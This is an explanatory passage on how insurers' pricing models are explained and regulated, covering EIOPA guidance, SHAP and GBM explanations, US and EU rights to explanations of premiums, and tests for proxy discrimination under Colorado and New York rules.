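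An insurer remains responsible for a model it buys. If the vendor refuses to disclose how its score works, EIOPA expects the insurer to reduce the resulting risk through contract terms, outside audits or its own tests. For example, the insurer could send the vendor profiles of 1,000 invented customers who differ in only one fact and record how the score changes. This would show some of the score's behaviour but not its formula.

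### Accepted ways to explain a model

EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain the outcomes of AI systems meaningfully, and it gives several ways of doing so:

| Approach | Example in motor pricing |
|---|---|
| Use an explainable algorithm instead of a black box | Set prices with an explainable boosting machine |
| Use complex AI only to challenge or refine a traditional model | Let a GBM find interactions, then add the useful ones to a GLM |
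| Apply explanation tools to a complex model | Set prices with a GBM and explain them with SHAP |
| Give a statistical explanation instead of an exact one | Report that being under 25 raises the price by 30% to 70% for most customers |

Only the first two approaches let the insurer set prices with a model that people can read. An insurer that uses explanation tools should document and address their assumptions and limitations. For SHAP, these would include the choice of reference customers. The insurer should also justify and document any statistical explanation. EIOPA does not rank the four approaches.

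The explanation should suit its audience. Customers can ask for a simple account of how the system influenced a decision that matters to them. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how the system works.

That request is hard to meet with a GBM. EIOPA notes that SHAP and LIME focus on local explanations, and combining many of them does not automatically produce a global one. Suppose living in a city adds €60 to the price for half of an insurer's city customers and takes €60 off for the other half, depending on their cars. The average SHAP value for living in a city is then zero, which suggests that it does not matter. Averaging the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs gives €60, but does not show who pays more. The supervisor would need to see the effect separately for each type of car.

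### A motor GBM as an example

Suppose an insurer wants to use a gradient boosting machine (GBM) to price motor policies for 300,000 customers, who pay an average of €550 a year, or €165 million in total. The insurer should rate the model's impact as high because the cover is compulsory, the model affects many people, and the website quotes the model's prices without human review.

The insurer first compares the GBM with readable models on customers whose data was not used to train any of them. If the GBM's deviance is only 0.05% lower than that of the best readable model, the insurer has little reason to use the GBM. If it is 0.6% lower, the insurer might keep the GBM but would need to explain it properly.

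The global account could begin with the model's purpose, its data and a ranking of its factors. It could then show a curve for each factor, the number of customers in each part of the curve, and the strongest interactions. A comparison with the insurer's GLM would also help. If the two prices are within 10% of each other for 90% of 300,000 customers, the supervisor can concentrate on the other 30,000.

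An insurer can test some of these differences against claims. Suppose the GLM predicts 250 claims a year for 5,000 rural drivers and the GBM predicts 312. The standard error would be about 16 to 18 claims, so one year's data would usually show which prediction is closer. For a group of 100 such drivers, the models would predict about five and six claims, and a year's data would be almost useless for choosing between them. The insurer would have to justify that difference in some other way, or reduce it.

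An annex to the Opinion lists 11 kinds of record that an insurer could keep for higher-risk systems. The list comes from a group of outside experts and is only illustrative. The motor insurer's records might include these:

| Record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for using AI | The GBM separates low-risk and high-risk drivers better than the current GLM |
| Data preparation | The range of each factor, and how the team treated missing mileage figures |
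| Technical choices | Why the team chose a GBM, which readable models it tested, and what it gave up in explainability |
| Code and data | The code, software versions, training data, settings and random seeds |
| Performance | The results on unseen customers, and the level that would trigger a review |
| Impact assessment | Why the impact is high, and how each measure reduces the risk |

Without the random seeds, an auditor who rebuilt the GBM could not easily tell whether a difference in price came from chance or from an undocumented change. If storing all the training data is too burdensome, the annex allows other measures that keep the model auditable. The Actuarial Association of Europe likewise asks that expectations about reproducibility and long-term storage be reasonable.

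The insurer also needs someone with the authority to withdraw the GBM, and a previous rating table to replace it. Otherwise, staff who find a serious error might have to choose between charging prices they know are wrong and selling no policies.

### The international guidance and the UK

The IAIS's application paper of July 2025 addresses similar topics for supervisors worldwide, including governance, robustness, explainability and fairness. It explains how to apply existing IAIS principles to AI and does not bind insurers. EIOPA describes its expectations as aligned with the IAIS's work.

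But an insurer could defend a slightly more accurate GBM more easily under the IAIS paper than under EIOPA's Opinion, because only the Opinion requires that there be no suitable alternative.

The UK has left the EU, so the AI Act does not govern the prices that UK insurers charge at home. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how insurers treat customers, said in 2024 and 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Under its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, insurers must provide fair value and monitor the results for customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' finances, published detailed principles on model risk in 2023 but addressed them to banks.

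An insurer can check whether it complies with one of the FCA's pricing rules without explaining its model. Since January 2022, the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from quoting existing customers a higher renewal price than they would offer an equivalent new customer. The insurer can test this by pricing a renewing customer as if that customer were new. If the renewal price is £520 and the new customer's price is £500, the insurer has broken the rule, whether it used a GLM or a GBM. But the test cannot show whether £500 was a fair price.

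### How faithful does an explanation have to be?

Neither the AI Act nor the guidance from EIOPA and the IAIS sets a numerical standard for how closely an explanation must match the model. A supervisor could fairly easily set one for surrogate models, for example by requiring the surrogate's prices to be within 5% of the pricing model's for 95% of customers, with a separate limit on the error for any group.

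The same test would be useless for SHAP because exact SHAP values always add up correctly. Every explanation would pass, even if readers mistook the amounts for possible savings.

A more useful test would change one fact at a time for perhaps 1,000 customers and compare the model's new prices with those a reader would predict from the explanation. Predictions from a GLM's rating table would match exactly. Predictions from a GBM's curves might be close for most customers and far off for some, and the supervisor would still have to decide how large an error to accept.

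EIOPA also does not specify how much extra accuracy justifies a less explainable model, so national supervisors could reach different conclusions about the same GBM. EIOPA plans to examine their practices in August 2027, two years after the Opinion, and may issue more detailed guidance on particular AI systems.

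## How to explain a premium to a policyholder

Supervisors can examine an insurer's pricing model, but policyholders have a right to an explanation only in some cases. In the US, the right depends on whether the insurer used a credit report and on where the policyholder lives. In the EU, it depends on whether a human took part in the decision and on the type of insurance.

### Adverse action notices

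Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law of 1970, an insurer must send a customer an adverse action notice if a consumer report, such as a credit report, leads it to refuse or cancel a policy, worsen its terms or charge more. Section 1681m of Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires the notice to explain how to reach the agency that supplied the report, and that the customer can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors.

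The required disclosures do not include the insurer's reasons, so a customer can learn that a credit report raised the premium without learning which entry did so. The law also requires the insurer to disclose any credit score it used, but defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behavior, such as default. It is doubtful whether that definition covers a score that predicts insurance claims.

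A price is an increase only in comparison with another price, and a new customer has no earlier premium. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). Ajene Edo had bought a motor policy from GEICO at more than its best rate and received no notice. Edo argued that GEICO should have sent one because a better credit score would have lowered the price. GEICO replied that it would have charged the same with a "neutral" score, calculated without any credit history.

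The Court sided with GEICO. A new customer's price can count as an increase, but only if it is higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored the credit report. At renewal, the comparison is with the previous price. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 with a neutral score and $800 with the best score:

| Customer | Price | Is a notice due? |
|---|---|---|
| New, with a poor score | $1,150 | Yes, the report added $150 |
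| New, with a fairly good score | $950 | No, the report lowered the price |
| New, would pay $850 but for an error in the report | $980 | No, despite the error |
| Renewing, with a worse score than last year | $900, up from $800 | Yes, the price rose |
| Renewing, with the same poor score | $1,150, unchanged | No |

The customer in the third row loses $130 and gets no notice that would prompt them to check the report. The Court accepted that its rule left this loophole but thought the alternative was worse. Only a minority of customers get the best rate, so insurers would have to send notices to nearly everyone else. The justices predicted that people would treat these notices like junk mail, but the opinion cites no measurements to support this.

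As with SHAP values, the measured effect of a customer's score on the premium depends on the reference used. A customer whose premium is $950 pays $150 more than they would with the best score, but $50 less than they would with a neutral score.

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance calls for insurers to send a notice even if the report played only a small part in the decision. This is consistent with the Court's test as long as the report changed the price. An insurer would need to send a notice if the report added $5 to the premium, but not if it read the report and the price stayed the same.

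### Reasons for a credit-based score

Many states require insurers to give the reasons that federal law leaves out. These states often follow the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002) from NCOIL, an organization of state legislators that most recently readopted it in November 2025. Under the model act, an insurer that takes adverse action because of credit information must tell the customer up to four factors that most influenced the decision. Insurance Journal's *Most States Opt for Limited Regulation of Insurance Scoring* (2003) reported that 19 states passed laws on insurance scoring that year and 13 of them followed the model.

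A list of factors can still be too vague to use. The Arkansas statute rules out general terms such as "poor credit history" (PocketLaw, *Adverse action notification*). Maine requires the notice to be clear and specific enough for the customer to identify why the insurer acted (Insurance Journal, 2015). But the consumer group CEJ (2009) complained that NCOIL's model law lets insurers use standard industry reasons. A phrase like "balances too high" could satisfy such a rule without telling the customer which balances are too high or by how much.

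The Washington Administrative Code requires an insurer to describe the item in the customer's credit history that affected the score, how it affected the score, and anything the customer can do to improve it. For example, an insurer might write: "You have used $9,000 of your $10,000 credit card limit, which lowered your score. Paying off part of the balance may raise it."

### Rules for any increase at renewal

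Most premium increases have nothing to do with credit. Washington State introduced a broader rule in June 2024, which PIA Western Alliance's *Washington Insurers Must Explain Premium Hikes Under Expanded Transparency Rule* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the country. It covers home and motor insurance, and the state's insurance commissioner adopted an amended version on July 2, 2026:

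| From | What the insurer must provide |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | A reason for any increase at renewal, within 20 days of a written request |
| November 2026 | An email address for these requests |
| March 2027 | Up to three main reasons, still on request |
| January 2029 | An automatic notice when the premium rises by 10% or more |

The commissioner delayed the automatic notices from 2027 to 2029 because insurers needed more time. The version of *Premium change transparency* (2026) that the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner proposed in May requires no amounts for the three reasons due from March 2027, but from 2029 insurers must give the dollar or percentage change for each one. Insurers may name a composite variable, such as a score built from several facts, only if they explain the increase that the variable caused.

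Oregon has had a similar rule since April 2026, also for customers who ask in writing. *Rulemaking for HB 2563 (2025) Insurance Premium Increase Notices* (Oregon Department of Consumer and Business Services, 2026) requires the insurer to explain one to four factors. Each must account for more than 2% of the current premium and be among the four largest in dollars. If no factor passes 2%, the insurer must explain everything that contributed.

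### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When an insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

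It is unclear how many insurance prices this covers. A website that quotes €570 instead of €550 without human review has made an automated decision, but a €20 difference is hardly a significant effect. A driver whose quote is so high that they cannot afford compulsory cover would have a stronger case.

An outside company's score may count as an automated decision even when the insurer makes the final one. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the scores that the German credit agency SCHUFA supplies to lenders. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If an insurer refused every applicant with a score above 90, the score's vendor could owe those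 applicants an explanation. This would be much harder to argue if the score only changed the premium by 2%.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what a customer should be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the credit company told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

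The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that one way to meet the standard could be to tell her how different facts would have changed the result.

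That suggestion works for any pricing model, even a GBM. The words "actually applied" also matter for models that people cannot read. If an insurer wrote its explanations from a simpler surrogate model, and the surrogate was wrong about a customer's price, the insurer would be describing principles it had not applied.

The credit company had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. EU countries cannot set a general rule in favor of secrecy, as Austria had done.

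Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to a clear explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People can use this right if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In insurance, it can help only applicants for life and health cover. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply even if an underwriter approved the price. However, applicants may find it of little use before the main high-risk duties start in December 2027.

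Under paragraph 3.28 of EIOPA's Opinion, if an AI system influenced a motor or home insurance decision that materially affects a customer, the insurer should explain that influence on request in "simple, clear and non-technical language". EIOPA also wants insurers to tell brokers, where relevant, when a decision is based on an AI system. Otherwise, a broker might have to answer a customer's question about a price without knowing that a model had set it. The Opinion is guidance for supervisors, so a customer could not rely on it in court as they could on the GDPR.

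### Dividing an increase between two causes

None of these rules tells an insurer exactly how to divide an increase among its causes. Suppose a driver's premium rises from $1,000 to $1,188. The insurer has raised everyone's prices by 8%, and it has added a surcharge of 10% because this driver had an accident: $1,000 × 1.08 × 1.10 = $1,188. As with the Las Vegas family's premium, the dollar amounts depend on which change the insurer counts first:

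| Method | General increase | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| General increase first | $80 | $108 |
| Accident first | $88 | $100 |
| Average of the two | $84 | $104 |

The disagreement is over $8, the 10% surcharge on the $80 general increase. The driver owes it only because both changes happened. SHAP would split it equally between the two changes, as in the last row.

The first row is probably best for a notice. If the insurer removed the accident from the driver's record, the new premium would be $1,080, so the accident costs the driver $108 this year. The $104 in the last row does not match any saving the driver could make. The insurer should use the same order for every customer so that it can't pick whichever one makes its price increase look smallest.

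The order can also affect what the law requires, and Oregon's rule does not specify one. The insurer must explain a factor only if it accounts for more than 2% of the current premium, which is $20 if the current premium means last year's $1,000. If the general increase had been 1.9%, it would come to $19 when counted before the accident and $20.90 when counted after it, so the insurer would have to explain it only in the second case.

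### A good notice and a poor one

A good notice for this driver might read:

> Your premium is going up from $1,000 to $1,188 a year, for two reasons. First, we raised prices for all our motor customers in this state by 8%, because repairs now cost more. This adds $80 and brings your premium to $1,080. Second, our claims file lists you as the driver at fault in an accident on March 3, 2026. We add 10% for an at-fault accident, which comes to $108. We will remove this surcharge at your 2029 renewal. If you were not at fault, or the accident did not involve you, please call or email us. If we correct the file, your premium will be $1,080.

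A poor one might read:

> Your renewal premium depends on factors including your risk profile, your claims history and market conditions. Our pricing system uses more than 100 data points to offer you a competitive rate. You can find the details in our filed rating plan.

The second notice could be entirely true and still leave the driver unaware that the insurer blames them for an accident. The first notice contains statements the driver can check and dispute. If the other car caused the crash, the driver could save $108 this year and similar amounts until 2029 with a phone call.

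In practice, the good notice would also need the policy number and the insurer's contact details, as in Washington's proposed template. If the insurer learned about the accident from a consumer reporting agency instead of its own claims file, it might also have to send an adverse action notice. An insurer that used a GBM would have to change the sentence "We add 10% for an at-fault accident", because the percentage might differ for other drivers, but it could keep the $108 figure.

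### Reasons and advice

Knowing why a premium went up does not necessarily help someone pay less. The driver cannot undo the accident or the general increase. They might save money by choosing a higher deductible, but their current deductible did not make the premium go up, so it does not belong in a list of reasons.

An explanation can also be mistaken for advice. "A 50-year-old would pay $200 less" helps explain a young driver's price but is useless as advice. Telling someone they owe too much on a credit card gives them both a reason and something to act on, although paying off the debt might take years.

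When it proposed Washington's original premium-change rule, the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2023) argued that insurers were not telling customers how to reduce their risks or costs. But the notice it designed contains only the reasons for the increase. The state's older rule on credit scores does require insurers to describe any action that may help.

To give useful advice, the insurer has to calculate a new price and mention what the customer would give up. Suppose raising the driver's deductible from $500 to $1,000 multiplies the premium by 0.92, which lowers it by about $95. The driver would then pay up to $500 more for each claim. On average, the change saves money if they expect fewer than 0.19 claims a year, or roughly one every five years. It is still a bad idea for a driver who could not find $1,000 after a crash.

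Advice on lowering a premium should also not promise a lower risk. An insurer that charges less for cars with a certain alarm can tell customers how much they would save by fitting one. It should not say that the alarm prevents thefts, because people who buy alarms may also park more carefully.

### Do people use these explanations?

Field trials that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in 2015 give some of the best evidence on renewal notices. Insurers sent different versions to more than 300,000 home and motor customers. Printing last year's premium next to the new one led 11% to 18% more customers to switch or negotiate when the price had risen sharply. Simpler wording and an information leaflet had little or no effect. So the two amounts at the top of the good notice may affect customers' decisions more than the explanation below them, although the trials did not test notices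 that gave individual reasons for an increase.

Customers may also struggle with ordinary insurance terms. George Loewenstein and colleagues surveyed Americans with private health insurance in 2013, and only 14% correctly answered questions about all four basic features of a policy, including the deductible. A notice that attributes a premium increase to "a change in your deductible relativity" would probably confuse most people.

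In experiments published in 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues tested whether explanations make automated decisions seem fair. They showed people invented cases, including one about car insurance, with different kinds of explanation. One kind listed how much each fact had counted, and another described what would have changed the result. Among 325 people who each saw a single kind, the choice of explanation made little difference to how fair the decision seemed. It made more difference among 65 people who saw several kinds and could compare them. The researchers concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions. The first result is more relevant to insurance because a real customer normally sees only one notice, but a customer who thinks a decision is fair may still not understand it.

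There is better evidence that checking the facts can be worthwhile. In a study the FTC reported in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports. About a quarter found at least one potentially important error, and 13% saw their score change after they disputed errors. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for products such as car loans or insurance. These people had expert help, so fewer people would probably find and correct errors after an ordinary notice.

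None of these studies tested whether people who read the reasons for a premium increase could later explain it. An insurer could test this cheaply by sending two versions of a notice to random groups of customers and asking each group a few questions. It could also count how many customers corrected a mistake. Oregon will start collecting data in April 2028, when insurers must report how many renewal premiums rose and how many customers asked why. The data will show how often people use the right to an explanation, but not whether the answers helped them.

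### Gaming, secrecy and overload

As with false addresses, the main remedy for gaming is to check what customers declare. If a notice tells people who drive 10,400 miles a year that they would save $60 by driving less than 10,000, some will report 9,900 without driving any less. The insurer should therefore check the odometer or replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual change in price.

More awkwardly, honest customers may stop making small claims. A surcharge of $108 a year for three years comes to $324. A driver with a $700 dent and a $500 deductible would receive only $200 from the insurer, so not claiming would be cheaper. The insurer saves $200 but may lose information about who has accidents. This is a drawback of surcharging small claims, though, and it would be strange to defend the surcharge by hiding it from the people who pay it.

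An insurer can reasonably keep a vendor's whole formula secret, but secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the reasons for a single price. The good notice above discloses two percentages, and a competitor could learn as much by requesting quotes on the insurer's website and changing one fact at a time. US law has long treated the two kinds of disclosure separately. Insurance Journal (2003) reported that under NCOIL's model law, the insurance department protects a filed scoring model as a trade secret, while the customer still receives the main reasons for an adverse action.

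Notices also cost money to prepare. Elizabeth New, in *Transparency of this sort is likely to increase insurance costs*, a commentary for a Washington think tank, objects that customers will pay for them. The cost should be modest once an insurer has automated the calculation, but the insurer also has to pay staff to answer calls from customers who disagree.

Limiting the number of reasons keeps notices short but can leave out most of the explanation. Suppose ten changes each add 1.7% to a $1,000 premium. Together they raise it to about $1,184, almost as much as in the accident example, although each adds less than $20. From March 2027, a Washington insurer could name three of the ten and leave about 70% of the increase unexplained. Oregon's rule would require all ten, because none exceeds 2%. The insurer could first tell such a customer that many small changes caused the increase, then list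 them in order of size.

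## How to check whether a rating factor stands in for a protected characteristic

An insurer can state clearly that a postcode adds 50% to a premium without explaining why the postcode matters. The area may have dangerous junctions. Or many residents may belong to an ethnic group whose claims cost more on average, in which case the insurer is charging for ethnicity without asking about it. The postcode is then a proxy, a permitted factor that carries information about a protected characteristic. The relativity is 1.5 in both cases, so a fully readable model can still discriminate.

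### Engine size and height

A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from charging men and women different prices, but it let countries allow exceptions where statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the provision allowing these exceptions, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from December 21, 2012. Insurers then needed to know whether they could still use rating factors that correlate with sex.

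A footnote in EIOPA's 2025 Opinion repeats the European Commission's position on proxies for sex. A motor insurer may charge more for a larger engine, even if men drive more powerful cars on average. It must not base prices on a driver's height or weight, because men are commonly taller and heavier than women. In general, insurers should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies its use and the use is appropriate and necessary.

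An insurer can test other factors by checking whether they still predict claims within each sex. Among men, drivers with larger engines probably still have more expensive claims. Taller men probably don't, so height would predict claims mainly because it is correlated with sex. Many factors fall in between, and the insurer then has to work out how much of the relativity comes from the protected characteristic.

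### A postcode with two explanations

Suppose customers in group A cost an insurer $100 a year on average and customers in group B cost $200. The two groups are the same size, and customers are split equally between two postcodes, Northside and Southside. Where people live makes no difference to their claims.

| | Northside (80% group B) | Southside (20% group B) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group A | $100 | $100 |
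| Expected cost, group B | $200 | $200 |
| Price from a model that ignores group | $180 | $120 |
| Discrimination-free price | $150 | $150 |

The model that ignores group charges 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $100 = $180 in Northside. Its relativity for Northside compared with Southside is 1.5, which matches the 50% higher claims there. The US standard requires price differences to reflect differences in expected costs, so a supervisor who checked only that would find nothing wrong. But a group A customer in Northside pays $60 more than a group A customer in Southside with the same expected claims.

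Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, set out the difference between the two prices in the table. If x stands for the permitted factors, d for the protected characteristic and μ(x, d) for the expected cost given both, then:

price that ignores group = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

discrimination-free price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

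The sums run over the groups. P(d | x) is a group's share of customers with those permitted factors, such as 80% in Northside. A model that isn't given the protected characteristic still uses this share implicitly, because the postcode's average cost depends on it. The second formula uses the group's share of all customers instead, so the price is 0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $100 = $150 in both places.

The method keeps any effect the postcode itself has on claims. Suppose dangerous junctions make claims in Northside 10% more expensive for both groups, raising them to $110 and $220. The model that ignores group now charges $198 there, a relativity of 1.65. The discrimination-free price is $165, which is 1.10 times the $150 in Southside. The remaining factor of 1.50 came from the mix of groups.

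An insurer can use an ordinary generalized linear model (GLM) to keep a rating factor from standing in for a protected group. Suppose it fits the model with group as a rating factor and gets relativities of 1.10 for Northside, 1.0 for group A and 2.0 for group B. It then charges everyone the average of the two group relativities, (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5. With a base premium of $100, a Northside customer pays $100 × 1.5 × 1.10 = $165. The insurer can still publish the result as a table. If the GLM has no interactions between group and the other factors, the other factors' relativities need no further adjustment.

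These prices average $157.50, slightly less than the average claims of $159, because more of the expensive group live in the expensive postcode. Raising all prices by about 1% would close the gap. Lindholm and colleagues also allow the insurer to choose different weights for the groups, and a weight of 51.4% for group B would also close the gap.

### The missing data

The insurer needs to know past customers' groups to fit the model, but it can quote a new customer $165 without knowing theirs. It may already know past customers' sex but is much less likely to know their ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues accept that collecting such information for every policy will generally not be feasible. An insurer that never records ethnicity can't easily find out whether its prices depend on it.

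One solution is a neural network that learns from the customers whose protected group is known and predicts the group of the rest. On artificial data with complete information, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When much of the information was missing, it was far more accurate than a network trained only on the complete records. These results don't prove that it would work on a real portfolio, where people willing to state their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse. The network is also unreadable, unlike the model it replaces, but an insurer could keep a GLM for pricing and use the network only to check it.

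The formula also depends on a good estimate of μ(x, d). If the data include very few group B customers with a certain type of car, their estimated cost may be badly wrong, and averaging over groups won't correct the error.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes work that refines this idea by tracing a protected characteristic's influence along separate causal pathways. A regulator could then allow sex to affect the price through engine size, for example, but not through height.

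### Colorado's law and its unfinished test

In July 2021, Colorado passed *Senate Bill 21-169*, the first US law aimed at this problem. It covers external consumer data (such as credit scores, locations, purchasing habits, education and occupation) and the models that use them. Using such data is unfair discrimination if the data correlate with a protected characteristic and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability.

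It is unclear how this definition would apply to Northside. In the version without the junctions, the model that ignores group charges group B an average of $168 and group A an average of $132. An insurer could argue that the $36 gap is reasonable when the gap in claims is $100. A critic could answer that the postcode itself has no connection with losses.

The law left the details to regulations for each type of insurance. The first regulation, on governance, applied to life insurers from November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private motor insurance and health benefit plans from October 15, 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their external data and models, monitor them, and maintain controls designed to detect and correct unfair discrimination by race. They must also give customers the information they need to take meaningful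 action after an adverse decision.

Since July 1, 2026, motor and health insurers that use such data have had to file a yearly report in which an officer attests to compliance. An insurer that can't attest must file a corrective action plan. Penalties for breaking the rules include fines and license suspension.

The regulation refers to a quantitative test that does not yet exist. In 2023 the state proposed one for life insurance, Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. It has four steps:

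1. Estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white, from their name and location.
2. Use regression to compare approval rates and premiums between these groups. The insurer may control for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Continue only if a difference has a p-value below 0.05 and is large enough. The threshold is five percentage points for approval rates. For premiums, it is 5% above the average for all policies.
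4. Fit two further regressions with all the underwriting variables, one with race and one without. If the coefficient of any external variable differs between them, that variable is unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must take steps to fix the problem immediately.

In the example, group B's average premium of $168 is 12% above the overall average of $150, so a similar test for motor insurance would reach the fourth step. That step is flawed because it models the premiums the insurer charged rather than claims. Everyone in Northside pays $60 more than everyone in Southside, whatever their group. Once the regression includes the postcode, group explains nothing further, so the Northside coefficient stays at $60 and the postcode passes. If the insurer modeled claims instead, the coefficient would fall from $60 to zero when group was added to the regression.

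The fourth step could also be too strict. A straight-line regression rarely fits real premiums perfectly, so adding race will usually shift the coefficients a little, and the draft sets no minimum size for that shift.

Milliman's *Protecting consumers* (2024) calls the required method of estimating race fairly accurate but notes that names and locations don't reliably indicate many people's race. Using location is especially problematic when the test concerns postcodes. If the insurer used only location and assigned everyone in Northside to group B, it would measure a $60 gap between the groups instead of the true $36. Adding names reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

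Colorado still has no test in force. In April 2025, the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) commented on the state's plans to collect data for a motor insurance test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) then excused life insurers from describing test results, but only in their reports for 2024 and 2025. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a version reissued on June 10, 2026 extends the waiver to motor and health insurers and keeps it in place until the state adopts a testing rule for each type of insurance.

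### New York's three steps

New York's insurance regulator took a different approach in July 2024 with Circular Letter No. 7, which covers the use of external data and AI in underwriting and pricing for all types of insurance. As Gaul and Potesky (2024), in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*, explain, it expects insurers to test before they use a system, at regular intervals afterwards and whenever they make a material change. The assessment has three steps:

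1. Check whether the data or the model has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers in a protected class. If not, the assessment can stop.
2. If it does, look for a legitimate and lawful reason. Without one, the insurer has to change the system and start again.
3. If there is a reason, search for a less discriminatory method that would still meet the insurer's legitimate business needs. If one exists, the insurer should adopt it and repeat the assessment.

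Consumer Reports' *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024) treats the third step as a duty to look proactively for less discriminatory algorithms. An insurer that finds no alternative must search again at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2024).

In the case with the dangerous junctions, the Northside relativity of 1.65 would raise a concern at the first step. The insurer could point to the junctions at the second step. But the junctions justify charging only 10% more in Northside than in Southside, so a relativity of 1.10 would be an obvious alternative at the third step.

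The letter sets no thresholds, so two insurers could measure the same gap and reach opposite conclusions. It also doesn't expect insurers to collect more personal data, so they test only for characteristics they already know or can reasonably infer. The protected classes in New York law include victims of domestic abuse and living organ donors, whom few insurers could identify.

| | Colorado's draft test | New York's circular letter |
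|---|---|---|
| Insurance covered | Life | All types |
| Characteristics | Race and ethnicity | Any protected class the insurer can identify or reasonably infer |
| Threshold | p below 0.05, and a gap of five points or 5% | None |
| Consequence | Find the variable responsible and fix the outcome | Justify the effect, then look for an alternative |
| Status | Not adopted as of June 2026 | Adopted in July 2024 |

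More states may follow. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported a new proposal on December 4.

### Should supervisors test outcomes?

Consumer groups want supervisors to compare what different groups pay. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) objected to insurers setting prices with "highly questionable socioeconomic data" such as credit history, education and occupation. Colorado's legislators were also concerned that such data could make insurance less available and less affordable for protected groups. Northside supports their case, because neither reading the rating table nor comparing prices with claims would reveal the proxy.

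Many insurers and actuaries consider a price difference fair if it reflects a difference in cost. EIOPA warns that some tests of fairness between groups could contradict actuarial fairness, under which customers with the same risk pay the same price. Insurers also raise practical objections. Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reports that the American Council of Life Insurers called an early Colorado draft on governance "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable. Milliman reports that motor insurers worry about delays to rate filings and about new rules for long-accepted factors such as where a driver keeps the car.

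The best technical argument against relying on outcomes comes from Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. They invented a portfolio in which the protected characteristic adds no information about claims once the insurer knows two permitted factors. The first factor determines a customer's average claims, and the second affects only how much the claims vary. A price based on the first factor is therefore free of proxy discrimination, but it fails three common tests:

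- Statistical parity, which requires every group to have the same distribution of prices.
- Equalized odds, which requires the same distribution of prices among customers with the same actual claims.
- Predictive parity, which requires the same distribution of claims among customers who pay the same price.

The price fails the first test because the first factor has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic. Another insurer could use the same factor freely if its customers happened to show no such correlation, which would be strange. The price also fails the third test, but this is less serious because customers who pay the same price have the same average claims in every group, and only the variability differs. A supervisor who compared average claims would find no fault with the price.

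The discrimination-free prices in the example with dangerous junctions also fail the first test. Group B pays an average of $162 and group A pays $153, because more of group B live near the junctions. The extra $9 isn't proxy discrimination, but a test of average prices can't distinguish it from proxy discrimination. Some people will still think that group B shouldn't have to pay for dangerous roads, which is a reasonable political view.

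A difference in outcomes is therefore better used to start an investigation than to decide its result. New York's letter uses it this way, since an insurer can still justify the difference at the second step. Similarly, the cost argument can justify the relativity of 1.10 for the junctions, but not 1.65 if the law forbids charging for group membership.

Competition is a harder problem for the reformers. In the version without the junctions, suppose one insurer charges $150 everywhere and a rival charges $120 in Southside. Southside customers will tend to switch to the rival, leaving the first insurer with Northside customers who pay $150 but cost an average of $180. An insurer can't safely adopt discrimination-free prices alone, so a supervisor who wants them would have to require every insurer to use them.

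### Finding the factor responsible

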